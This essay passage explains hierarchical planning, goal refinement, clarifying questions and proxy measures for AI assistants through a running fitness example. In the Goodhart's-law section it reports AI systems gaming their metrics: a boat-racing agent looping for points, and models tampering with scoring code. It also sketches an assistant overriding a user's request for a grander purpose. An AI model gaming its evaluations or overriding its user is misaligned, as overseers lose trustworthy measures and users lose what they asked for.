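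Bacchus and Yang (1991) named and defined this guarantee in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a concrete plan exists, the planner can turn every abstract plan into a concrete one without going back up a level. Mara's methods don't have this property, because a concrete plan exists (she can walk at lunchtime) but the abstract plan "evening walks" can't be turned into a concrete one.

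Bacchus and Yang studied hierarchies in which the abstract level omits some of each action's preconditions. Roughly, such a hierarchy is safe if the planner can always satisfy the omitted preconditions later without disturbing the abstract plan. Mara's planner can safely leave the route until later if there is somewhere to walk near both her home and her office, but it can't safely leave the free hour until later. Adding "an hour is free" to the preconditions of evening walks would make the planner reject those walks at the top level. But moving every detail to the top level would leave the planner without an abstract level to plan at.

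*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives a more general treatment. It uses two descriptions of what an agent can do, one abstract and one detailed, and a small program for carrying out each abstract action. If the two descriptions match closely enough, by a mathematical definition in the paper, the agent can plan with the abstract description and carry out the result in detail. To apply this to Mara, somebody would first need a detailed and accurate description of her week.

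The guarantee matters because planning in levels can save an enormous amount of searching. In a longer report, Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, work out how much. If a plan has ℓ actions and the planner has b choices for each, a search without levels may have to consider on the order of b^ℓ sequences. With nine actions and three choices for each, that is

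3⁹ = 19,683.

Now suppose the planner first finds an abstract plan of three steps, then works out three actions for each step separately. The search is

3³ + 3 × 3³ = 27 + 81 = 108.

This calculation assumes that the steps don't affect each other. If the time Mara spends on one step determines what she can do in the other two, the planner has to solve all three together and choose from all 19,683 sequences.

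It also assumes that the first abstract plan works. Bacchus and Yang use p for the probability that the planner can refine a plan at one level into a plan at the next. The downward refinement property corresponds to p = 1. If p is 0.9 and the chances are independent, a planner gets through five levels without backtracking 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of the time. If p is 0.5, the figure is only 3 per cent. In Bacchus and Yang's experiments with two planners, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined. Otherwise, it sometimes made the search less efficient. They also say that hierarchies rarely have the downward refinement property in practice.

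### Judging a step before working it out

People often commit to broad plans without knowing the details. *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation* (Wolfe, Marthi and Russell) gives the examples of "take out the trash" and "run for president", neither of which requires planning muscle movements in advance. This is harder for robots. The paper describes a one-armed robot that has to move a cookbook from the counter to a shelf and a remote control from the shelf to the coffee table. A planner that ignores the details may have the robot move the book first, but the book would then block the remote control.

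To avoid such mistakes, their own room-tidying planner worked out each plan down to individual motor commands before judging whether it was feasible. This made it too slow for tasks with more than about five objects. Their proposed solution was to give the planner two estimates of what each high-level action can achieve. The upper bound is a set of states that includes everything the action could bring about, and perhaps some things it couldn't. The lower bound includes only states that some way of carrying out the action is certain to reach. If R(h) is the set of states that action h can really reach, then

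lower(h) ⊆ R(h) ⊆ upper(h).

The planner can chain the estimates for successive actions and sometimes evaluate a whole plan without refining it. If the goal lies outside the upper bound, no refinement can reach it, and the planner can discard the plan. If the goal lies inside the lower bound, some refinement is sure to reach it, and the planner can commit to the plan. Otherwise, the planner has to refine the plan to find out whether it can reach the goal.

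For Mara, we can simplify each set of states to a number of minutes of exercise per week. Suppose she needs 100.

| Plan | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening walks around dinner | 0 | 20 | Discard |
| Lunchtime walks | 100 | 175 | Commit |
| Swimming | 0 | 180 | Check when the pool is open |

Wolfe and colleagues call this approach "angelic" because the planner itself chooses how to carry out each action, so it needs only one good way to do so. A robot can choose its own grip on a cookbook. But Mara's manager, who isn't trying to make her plan succeed, may decide whether she has a meeting at lunchtime. The lower bound should therefore count only the walks she could take whatever the manager does. If meetings could fill every lunch break, the lower bound falls to zero and the planner can't commit yet.

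### Checking a set of subgoals

Software engineers face a similar problem when they decide what a new system must do. KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") is a method for deriving a system's requirements from its goals. Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* describes how engineers using KAOS ask "why" to find higher goals and "how" to find lower ones, much as Mara's assistant does. KAOS adds a test of whether the lower goals are enough to achieve the higher one.

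One of its standard examples is an ambulance service that must get an ambulance to the scene within 14 minutes of a report. Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, divides this into allocating an ambulance, mobilising it and getting it to the scene. A set of subgoals SG₁ to SGₙ correctly refines a goal G if it meets three conditions:

- Completeness: {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G
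- Consistency: {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊭ false
- Minimality: {every subgoal except SGᵢ, Dom} ⊭ G, for each i

Dom stands for the known facts about the world. The symbol ⊨ means that if everything on the left is true, the right-hand side must be true, while ⊭ means that the right-hand side need not be true. So the subgoals and the facts together guarantee the goal, they don't contradict each other, and removing any subgoal would break the guarantee.

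To apply these conditions to Mara, we need a precise goal: in twelve weeks, she can climb the stairs at home while talking. Suppose that 100 minutes of brisk walking a week for twelve weeks would be enough, and that dinner fills her only free hour on most evenings. Two subgoals then meet all the conditions. The first is that Mara walks for 25 minutes at lunch on four workdays a week for twelve weeks, and the second is that she keeps the pace brisk. A small change to this set can break a single condition.

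| Subgoals | Condition that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lunchtime walks alone | Completeness | She could stroll |
| An hour's walk every evening, at a brisk pace | Consistency | Dinner already fills the hour |
| The lunchtime walks, a brisk pace and a new fitness watch | Minimality | The other two are enough without the watch |

The consistency condition is needed to rule out impossible plans, because in logic a contradiction implies everything. The evening walks contradict the facts, so without this condition they would formally guarantee that Mara can climb the stairs, along with any other outcome.

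Van Lamsweerde separates facts, which describe the world, from goals, which people can negotiate or weaken. If the assistant records Mara's seven o'clock dinner as a fact, it has to treat evening walks as impossible. It should record the dinner as a goal, because when she eats is her decision. The walks then conflict with something she wants, and she might decide to eat later on Wednesdays.

Missing subgoals are easy to overlook, and computers can help find them. In van Lamsweerde's railway example, engineers wanted each train to move on to the next block of track. Their subgoals required that the signal eventually change to "go" and that the train proceed when it did. A program searched for a sequence of events that satisfied the subgoals but not the goal, and found one in which the train went back to the previous block. The engineers had forgotten to require that the train wait where it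 was. The program searches only sequences up to a certain length, so it can reveal a gap but can't prove there are none.

*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses subgoals to save an expert's time in training an artificial agent. In one example, an agent has to leave a building by going to the lift, riding it down and walking out. The expert can check whether the agent reached the lift without correcting every step on the way. If each subgoal took 20 actions, the expert would make three checks instead of labelling 60 actions. This relies on something like completeness, because it works only if achieving the right subgoals is sure to complete the task. Mara could likewise tick off her walks without anyone measuring her breathing, but the ticks would show progress only if the walks were enough.

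Minimality is less clearly useful for someone like Mara. A spare walk on Friday violates it because four walks a week are enough, but she will probably miss some of the four. Van Lamsweerde recognises that engineers tend to imagine ideal systems, and adds a step called obstacle analysis to correct for this. Engineers list what could prevent each lowest-level goal, estimate how likely and serious each obstacle is, and add countermeasures where needed. The ambulance might get lost, break down or get stuck in traffic. Rain might prevent Mara's walks, and once it is on the list, an indoor route is no longer unnecessary. But the assistant can't plan for obstacles it hasn't thought of, such as her knee, which it still doesn't know about.

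### Why "be healthier" doesn't fit

The conditions apply only to what van Lamsweerde calls behavioural goals, which are either achieved or not. He contrasts them with soft goals, which a system can satisfy only to a greater or lesser degree. Engineers derive the system's operations from behavioural goals and use soft goals to choose between alternatives.

"Be healthier" is a soft goal, which makes it a poor test of whether a list of subgoals is complete. If it means being even slightly healthier than today, a single good night's sleep could achieve it and almost any plan would be complete, but if it means everything Mara cares about in her health, no list of subgoals could guarantee it. The goal is still useful for comparing options. For example, if lunchtime walks and swimming would both get her up the stairs, the assistant can ask which would also help her sleep.

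The conditions can be used only after somebody replaces "be healthier" with a precise goal, and they don't test whether that goal matches what Mara meant. An assistant could find complete, consistent and minimal subgoals for "lose eight kilos by Christmas", although Mara never asked to lose weight. Several precise goals would cover more of what she meant than one, but no calculation could show that they covered everything. As with any constitutive link, evidence that the goals match what she meant has to come from her reasons and her reactions to particular cases.

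The known facts are also less certain than the logic requires. Research on exercise might show that most people in Mara's position improve after twelve weeks of brisk walking, but that doesn't guarantee she will. If anaemia is causing her breathlessness, the fact that made the plan complete is false in her case. Van Lamsweerde's later work attaches probabilities to obstacles for this sort of reason. With probabilities, the assistant could estimate how likely the plan is to succeed, but it could no longer prove that it will.

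### Language models that write the subgoals

A language model can suggest ways to improve Mara's fitness without anyone having written methods for it. It can also interpret a vague request, which a classical planner can't. But in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that language models often invent facts or violate physical constraints when they plan over many steps. Their system, ValuePlanner, therefore has a language model choose the subgoals and a classical planner work out the actions. Ying and colleagues divided the work similarly to infer goals.

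ValuePlanner controls a simulated character who lives alone in a house with 94 objects. Nobody gives the character a task. It has a set of weights for seven values, including achievement, pleasure ("hedonism"), physical security and stewardship, which means looking after its surroundings. The researchers adapted these from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. The system tries to maximise

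ΔV = Σₜ w · ΔVₜ

where w is the list of weights and ΔVₜ lists how much the action at time t contributes to each value. For example, suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 points of stewardship and playing a game adds 6 points of pleasure. A character with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for pleasure gets 0.8 × 5 = 4 from cleaning and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 from playing, so it should clean first. With the weights reversed, cleaning is worth 1 and playing 4.8.

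OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, proposes a list of subgoals. A second copy criticises the list, checking whether other subgoals would produce more value and whether any could be merged, and the first copy revises it. Each subgoal must describe a lasting result, such as a cup being full of water. It cannot describe how to achieve that result, such as by turning on the tap, or a temporary state, such as standing in the kitchen.

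A classical planner called Fast Downward then searches for actions that would achieve each subgoal. If it finds none, the language model looks for the mistake and revises the list of subgoals. The language model also reviews the remaining subgoals after every success. For instance, if the character is already at the fridge, it can take out the milk it will need later.

A failed search proves that a subgoal is unreachable only if the planner has ruled out every possibility. Zhang and colleagues describe a failed search as such proof, but they gave the planner only 15 seconds per subgoal, and running out of time doesn't show that no plan exists. Even an exhaustive search covers only the actions and objects in the formal description. The language model has to treat a desk as something nobody can sit on unless the description lists it as something to sit on. The system can't add to the description,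 so it could never discover that a bowl also works as a lid.

The researchers tested ValuePlanner with five sets of weights and two starting conditions, such as being rested or exhausted. They compared it with four other ways of using a language model to plan. ReAct chooses one step at a time, Plan-and-Solve writes a whole plan in advance, Reflexion revises its plans using written feedback, and D2A generates plans from a character's desires. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, scored the behaviour for total value. GPT-5 also tried to infer the ranking of the character's priorities from the character's actions, and the researchers measured how well this matched the real ranking, with 1 as a perfect match.

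| System | Total value | Match with priorities | Different types of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner achieved the most value, more than twice as much as ReAct, although its scores varied widely (17.08 ± 7.15). Its behaviour matched the character's priorities no better than ReAct's did. An assistant with similar results would get more done for Mara without better reflecting what matters most to her.

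Most of ValuePlanner's lead came from the criticism. Without it, the average value was 12.42, barely above the best alternative. It rose to 14.61 with two rounds of criticism and 17.08 with four. Some of this improvement may be specific to the test, because the critic judged plans by the same formula that GPT-5 later used to score them. However, when thirteen participants chose which of two behaviours better served each value, their choices correlated strongly with GPT-5's scores.

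Reviewing the list during execution did not increase the total value. The average was higher without reviews, at 18.30, though the difference is small compared with the variation in scores. The rate of execution failures fell from 5.13 to 2.97 per cent with the reviews. Zhang and colleagues say the main benefit was better-organised behaviour with less walking back and forth, but they don't report measuring this.

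Both failure rates are low, but the character's world had a complete list of objects and exact rules for every action. Mara's assistant has no such list. It may also get part of her request wrong, as the agents that Li and colleagues tested often did. A classical planner wouldn't catch that mistake if the language model had written it into the subgoal.

The other difficulty in using this design for Mara is that an assistant would have to infer how much weight she gives each value, whereas the researchers assigned the character's weights. It would also need a different set of values. The character lives alone, so Zhang and colleagues left out three of Schwartz's values and merged care for others and following rules into a single value, stewardship of the home. ValuePlanner could therefore credit Mara's family dinner for the food, the pleasure and the ritual, but not for her being with her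 family.

### What a plan can guarantee

KAOS sets out what an engineer has to show before saying that a system will meet its goal:

R, E, D ⊢ G

R is the set of requirements on the software, E is what people and other parts of the world are expected to do, and D is the set of known facts. If all three hold, the goal G follows. Keeping four lunch breaks free in Mara's calendar belongs to R, because the assistant can be responsible for it. Her walks belong to E, because software can't make her take them. The effect of walking on her breathing belongs to D.

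A good planner can therefore guarantee that Mara will reach the goal as written, provided that she does her part and the assistant's picture of the world is right, but neither is certain. If there is a 60 per cent chance that she keeps up the walks for twelve weeks, and an 80 per cent chance that the walks are enough if she does, the plan has a 48 per cent chance of working (0.6 × 0.8), even when the planner makes no mistakes.

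Planning methods help most with checking whether subgoals advance an aim. They can also prevent damage to Mara's other aims, but only those that somebody has included, as the calendar included dinner. Even a flawless plan for losing eight kilos can't establish that she would endorse that goal, because the planner takes G as given.

A concrete plan may help Mara notice such a mistake, though. She might agree to "lose eight kilos" without much thought, then see a calorie limit next to every family dinner and realise this isn't what she wanted. The assistant should treat her objection as evidence about the goal. If it only looked for another method, it might move the calorie limits to her lunches and keep the wrong target.

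## Unstated conditions and when to ask about them

Mara could object to the calorie limits because she saw them in the plan. She is less likely to notice what a plan leaves out, for example if a running plan doesn't account for her knee.

An implicit subgoal is a condition that a person takes for granted and would insist on if asked. One of Mara's is to protect her knee. She didn't mention it in her request, but she could answer at once if the assistant asked whether any kind of exercise hurts.

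But a question can't reveal a preference that Mara hasn't formed yet. She may not know whether she would rather swim or cycle, because she has done neither since school. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what kind. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realise they want something restrained but revealing.

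The researchers trained models on simulated users who could state a preference only after the model had suggested it or shown an example. On a drawing task, instructing a Llama model to help users discover what they wanted, without training it, lowered its discovery score from 45.6 to 40.0 because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Training raised the score to 51.6. In a study with 75 people, 84 per cent of those who used a trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the untrained one, a difference of one person in groups of about 25.

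Mara would probably learn more from a trial swim and a trial bike ride than from a question. But the simulation assumes that people adopt only suggestions they were already disposed to like, and the coffee experiments are a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Conditions that seem unavoidable

People often leave out a condition because they can't imagine a plan that would break it. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., AAAI 2026) describes a tourist who asks an assistant for a route to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the city centre but doesn't mention it, because every route they know of goes through it. The assistant knows about the metro and sends them that way, so they miss the city centre.

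A bottleneck state is one that every successful plan must pass through. The city centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's picture of the city but not in the assistant's. Tulli and colleagues' method therefore treats the bottlenecks in the user's picture as candidate implicit subgoals. To test a state, the method penalises visiting it by more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive total reward, it reaches the goal without visiting the state, so the state is not a bottleneck.

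The assistant doesn't know exactly what the user believes, so it collects the bottlenecks from every set of beliefs the user might hold. If one plan can satisfy them all, it follows that plan without asking. Otherwise, it asks the user about the bottlenecks one at a time. It stops when a plan can satisfy all the bottlenecks the user has confirmed and all those it hasn't yet asked about, or when it knows that no plan can work.

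Suppose Mara thinks the gym is the only place to get fit. In every plan she imagines, she is at the gym, her friend is with her, and she uses machines that don't strain her knee. Then the gym closes for repairs. The assistant can't meet the first condition, so it asks whether she has to exercise at the gym. If she says no, it can suggest that she and her friend go swimming, which meets the other two conditions. This protects her knee without the assistant having to ask about it, and takes one question instead of three.

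If the friend is free only when the pool is shut, the remaining conditions conflict. The friends could run together, or Mara could swim alone. The method chooses the question with the lowest expected total cost:

cost of asking about s = C(s) + P(yes) × (later cost after yes) + P(no) × (later cost after no)

Let C(s), the burden of asking one question, be 1. Suppose there is a 66 per cent chance that Mara would insist on her friend's company and a 20 per cent chance that she would insist on sparing her knee. The assistant needs to ask the second question only if she answers yes to the first. Starting with the friend therefore takes 1 + 0.66 = 1.66 questions on average, and starting with the knee takes 1 + 0.20 = 1.20. The assistant should ask about the knee first, because it will probably hear that the knee is fine and can then plan the run.

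In simulations on 64-square grids, the method needed an average of 3.2 questions in three of the four layouts, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In the fourth, both approaches needed 3.2. Narrowing down the candidates took more than five minutes on a powerful server, and Mara's week has far more possible states than a small grid.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single targeted question and one that asked either 5 or 22 questions, depending on the scenario. About 69 per cent would rather buy the first one. But the method's guarantee assumes people always answer correctly, and only 68 per cent of the participants' answers matched the best way of doing the task. A robot using the method also can't ask about anything missing from its description of the world.

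### Clues in a plan that won't work

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, had earlier designed an algorithm for users who state their goals with a mistaken picture of what the machine can do. In their example, someone asks a household robot for tea. They tell it to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take down the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but the instructions are still evidence. The robot can work out what the person expects the kitchen to be like afterwards, and the real goal must lie within that expectation:

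stated goal ⊆ real goal ⊆ expected result

The expected result includes tea made from good leaves, but it also includes a ladder beside the cupboard. To estimate which facts matter, the algorithm looks for those that would explain why the person's plan takes so much trouble:

P(f is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |length of the person's plan − length of the shortest plan that includes f|)

The shortest plan is the shortest one according to the person's own understanding of the task, and β again describes how reliably the person chooses well. The tea plan has five steps. Making tea with any leaves would take two, so the fact that the tea contains water doesn't explain the three extra steps and gets a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05, when β is 1. Good leaves require all five steps and get a weight of 1. Having climbed the ladder also gets a weight of 1, so the robot needs to ask whether it matters.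 Once the robot learns that it doesn't, it can look for another way to reach the good leaves. The algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average in this example.

Asking "is that everything?" would not have worked, because nobody thinks to say that tea needs water. The robot has to ask about particular conditions. As with detours, a person's plan gives clues about a condition only when meeting it takes some effort. If Mara proposes the nearby gym, her plan shows nothing about her knee.

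Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them it asked no questions, because the robot could bring about everything the person expected. In the others it sometimes asked many, averaging 29 in the worst case. The algorithm also needs a full description of the person's mistaken beliefs, which Mara's assistant would have to infer.

### Whether language models notice hidden goals

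In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models a version of this problem in November. They created 100 problems in each of five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each problem had two to six goals, some of which they hid from the model. They gave the model the remaining goals, the actual state of the world, the person's beliefs about it, and the plan the person expected. In one prompt, they told the model that the person's real goals might differ from the stated ones and asked for a full list.

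None of the models asked a question. This is weak evidence about how they would treat a real user, because the prompt required a final answer in a set format. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions. Another language model, which knew the hidden goals, played the person and answered the questions. The original models then tried again, given the same prompt plus the answers. The table gives the share of problems in which a model listed every goal and no others.

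| Domain | Gemma, without questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, without questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (Blocksworld) | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making sandwiches (Childsnack) | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages (Driverlog) | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring with rovers (Rovers) | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Operating satellites (Satellite) | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

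Asking tripled Gemma's score on the blocks, but Qwen did worse in four of the five domains. One reason is that Qwen added goals nobody wanted in 36 per cent of its answers, up from 11 per cent. The simulated person was also unreliable. It often listed the hidden goals outright, but sometimes made false statements, such as that the goals in the file were complete. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of poor questions from that of poor answers. Both models are also small, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

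### What a question is worth

After Mara skipped the gym while her friend was away, the assistant put the probability that she goes for company at 0.66. Suppose a plan that fits her real reason is worth 10 points to her and one that doesn't is worth −5. If the assistant plans for company without asking, it can expect

0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × (−5) = 4.9.

Planning for exercise would be worth only 0.1. If a question settled the matter, the assistant would always choose the right plan and get 10, so the question is worth up to 10 − 4.9 = 5.1 points. In general, a question is worth the expected value of the best plan after the answer, minus the value of the best plan now. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent estimate this for several possible questions and subtract a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive,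 and otherwise acts.

Mara's answer may not be accurate, however. She might say "exercise" because it sounds like the right reason to go to a gym.

| How Mara answers | Expected value after asking | Worth of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 10 | 5.1 |
| Correctly 80% of the time, whatever her reason | 7 | 2.1 |
| Correctly 66% of the time, whatever her reason | 4.9 | 0 |
| Says yes to "Is it for the company?" 80% of the time when it is and 70% when it isn't | 4.9 | 0 |

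In the last row, a yes raises the probability of company to 0.69 and a no lowers it to 0.56. The assistant would plan for company either way, so the question takes up Mara's time without changing the plan.

Asking is also less valuable when one plan suits both explanations. If swimming with her friend would be worth 8 points whatever her reason, the assistant can get 8 without asking, and even a perfectly accurate answer would add only 2.

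Asking can be worthwhile even when an assistant is fairly sure of the answer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Mara has a bad knee, and a running plan is worth 10 points if she doesn't and −40 if she does. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If she answers accurately and the assistant drops the plan when her knee is bad, the expected value is 9, so asking adds 4 points. An agent that asked only when it was less than 90 per cent confident would skip this question. Dong and colleagues make the same objection to fixed confidence thresholds. They tested their method on tasks that included guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and choosing flights, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. But the method relies on the language model's own estimates of the probabilities.

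### Training models to ask

An untrained model can ask unnecessary questions and also fail to ask necessary ones. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a study of shopping conversations, an untrained model asked a question in 51.9 per cent of the cases that needed none, often about whether to add an item to the cart, and asked nothing in 73.9 per cent of the ambiguous cases. Training largely corrected both errors, though one training run produced a model that usually stopped after one question when it needed two or three. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also reports results separately for ambiguous and clear requests, so a model cannot score well by asking every time. *SpeakRL* (2025) used 25,000 synthetic conversations to teach models when and what to ask, and reports that they completed more tasks in shorter dialogues.

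Pranav and colleagues trained a model by removing details from image descriptions and rewarding it for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78 per cent of the missing details, compared with 28 per cent before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it did no better than the untrained model, so the improvement came from its questions. When it could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

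The training also helped 76 real people who were trying to reproduce a picture. They answered 2.8 questions per picture on average instead of 4.9, finished sooner and got closer matches, although the questions were longer. But they could look at the picture throughout, whereas Mara has no such reference for her healthier self and would have to guess some of her answers.

### Interruptions and silent mistakes

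Answering questions takes attention, and some questions take more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a penalty of one unit for each question, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have managed without it. Asking Mara when the gym opens would incur most of the last penalty, because the assistant can look that up, but asking about her knee would not.

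In a test of eight models on customer-service tasks, allowing only one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task reward. Models that asked more often did not reliably gain more from asking. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by a further 13 per cent, with little loss of reward.

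Searching for an answer spares the user a question but takes time, and each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for this decline. If there is a 60 per cent chance that Mara's records mention her knee, and each search would find an existing mention half the time, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. After one failure the chance is 21 per cent, and after two it is 14 per cent. In the paper's model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can carry on while it waits. The assistant could ask about the knee in the morning and compare pools and gyms until Mara replies.

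If an agent waits too long to ask, the answer can be useless. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at set points during the work. They measured how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts. On one set of tasks with unclear goals, agents did so 40 per cent of the time without the missing information. This rose to 78 per cent when they received it a tenth of the way through, almost as good as with full instructions, but only to 50 per cent when they received it 30 per cent of the way through. By 70 per cent, the information no longer helped. Missing details about which data to use could wait longer. Some of these averages come from few tasks, so the exact cut-off points are uncertain.

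In a separate test, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50 per cent of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. Newer models may time their questions better.

An interruption takes a few seconds of Mara's time, while a silent mistake could lead to weeks of exercise she didn't want or an injured knee. She notices every interruption immediately but may not notice a mistake for a month, so an assistant that learned only from her complaints would probably learn to ask too little.

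If the assistant can ask only two questions, it could first ask Mara whether any kind of exercise hurts, since her answer could rule out a whole plan. It could then ask what she would miss if the gym closed, a question that doesn't suggest an answer. It can look up the pool's opening hours itself, and Mara can find out whether she likes swimming by going once. If she doesn't reply, the assistant could book a single swim that she can cancel, but it shouldn't enter her for a half-marathon.

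## What goes wrong when a goal is made concrete at the wrong level

Asking about Mara's knee would stop the assistant from entering her for a half-marathon. A plan can also go wrong because the assistant is working at the wrong level of her goals, or on the wrong goal at the right level. Every step may then look sensible. This can happen in four ways.

| Failure | What happens | Example for Mara |
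|---|---|---|
| Too low | A measure, or the literal wording of a request, replaces the aim | The assistant pursues weight loss and ignores her breathing |
| Frozen | The subgoal outlives its reason | The assistant keeps her off the stairs after her knee has healed |
| Wrong branch | The subgoal serves a reading of the aim that she doesn't hold | The assistant works on her cholesterol when she wants to keep up with her daughter |
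| Too high | The assistant serves a grander purpose and overrides what she asked for | The assistant replaces family dinners with a nutrient drink |

One plan can have several of these faults. If the assistant set a weight target because it wrongly assumed Mara wanted to look slimmer, it would be on the wrong branch of her goal hierarchy. If it then ignored everything except her weight, it would also be working at too low a level.

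### When a measure replaces the aim

Suppose the assistant measures Mara's progress by her weight and compares two twelve-week plans, a strict diet (plan A) and brisk walking (plan B). The breathing score rates from 0 to 10 how easily she can talk while climbing the stairs.

| | Weight lost | Improvement in breathing score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 kg | 0 points |
| Plan B | 3 kg | 4 points |

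An assistant that maximises weight loss would choose plan A, which leaves Mara as breathless as before. Plan B serves her aim better. Better forecasts wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the forecasts in the table are already correct.

Adding her breathing to the calculation might not fix it either. If the assistant gives each kilo a weight of w and each breathing point a weight of 1 − w, plan A scores 8w and plan B scores 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w. Plan A wins whenever w is above 4/9, so with equal weights it still wins by 4 to 3.5. It would be safer to rule out any plan that improves her breathing by less than 3 points, and compare weight loss only among the plans that remain.

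A literal request can replace the aim in the same way. Mara might ask for the gym nearest her office because she wants to exercise at lunchtime and then go back to work. If that gym has no showers, an assistant that signs her up has done what she said, but she still won't be able to exercise during her workday.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in the 1970s when writing about British monetary policy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns that naive use of metrics can undermine the goal they were meant to serve. In 2018, he and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, all of which could affect Mara.

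- **Causal:** The measure and the aim go together, but changing the measure doesn't change the aim. Lighter people may climb stairs more easily partly because exercise both lowers weight and improves breathing. A diet lowers weight without the exercise. This is the main fault in plan A.
- **Regressional:** The measure reflects the aim plus other things, and choosing the highest score also selects for the other things. If the assistant compares fifty plans and picks the one with the largest predicted weight loss, that plan probably owes part of its lead to lost water or an optimistic prediction.
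- **Extremal:** The measure tracks the aim in the usual range but not beyond it. Losing a few kilos might help Mara on the stairs, while starving herself would cost her muscle and make the climb harder.
- **Adversarial:** Somebody with a different aim exploits the measure. A diet company that charges by the kilo could tell her to drink less on the day before each weigh-in.

The breathing score is also a proxy, since Mara could raise it by climbing more slowly. It is a better proxy than weight because she would have to do something odd to raise it without improving what she cares about.

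For years, AI systems have exploited the measures used to judge them. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. METR reported in 2025 that newer models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes got high marks on programming tasks by tampering with the code that scored or timed their work. If Mara judged her assistant by a chart of her weight, it could improve the chart by reminding her to weigh herself before breakfast, when she weighs less.

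### Managers who mistake the measure for the strategy

Goodhart's law can apply even when everyone remembers what the measure was for, but people can also forget. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described officials who learn to follow rules because the rules serve a purpose and end up treating obedience as the purpose. He called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the country continuously for five years, though he had been away on Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica.

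Accounting researchers have tested a similar mistake in experiments. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call it surrogation, in which managers don't fully appreciate that a measure only represents a strategy and act as though the measure were the strategy. For example, a company that wants to delight its customers may track survey scores, and its staff may start working to raise the scores rather than to delight customers. The idea draws on work by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who argued that people often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. Mara may find it hard to judge whether she is healthier, and may instead check whether she weighs less, which she can see at once on the scales.

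In two experiments, Choi and colleagues varied how a firm pays its managers. Surrogation was stronger when pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. A plausible reason is that several measures remind people that none of them is the whole strategy.

*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) compared bonuses with fixed pay. Eighty people recruited online played the manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose one of nine ways to cut costs. All nine met the numerical safety standard, but saving money could make the water worse and might harm the very young, the very old or the ill. Half the participants received a fixed payment and half received 20 per cent of the savings. On the scale of nine options, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about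 one standard deviation. Describing the city council as rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

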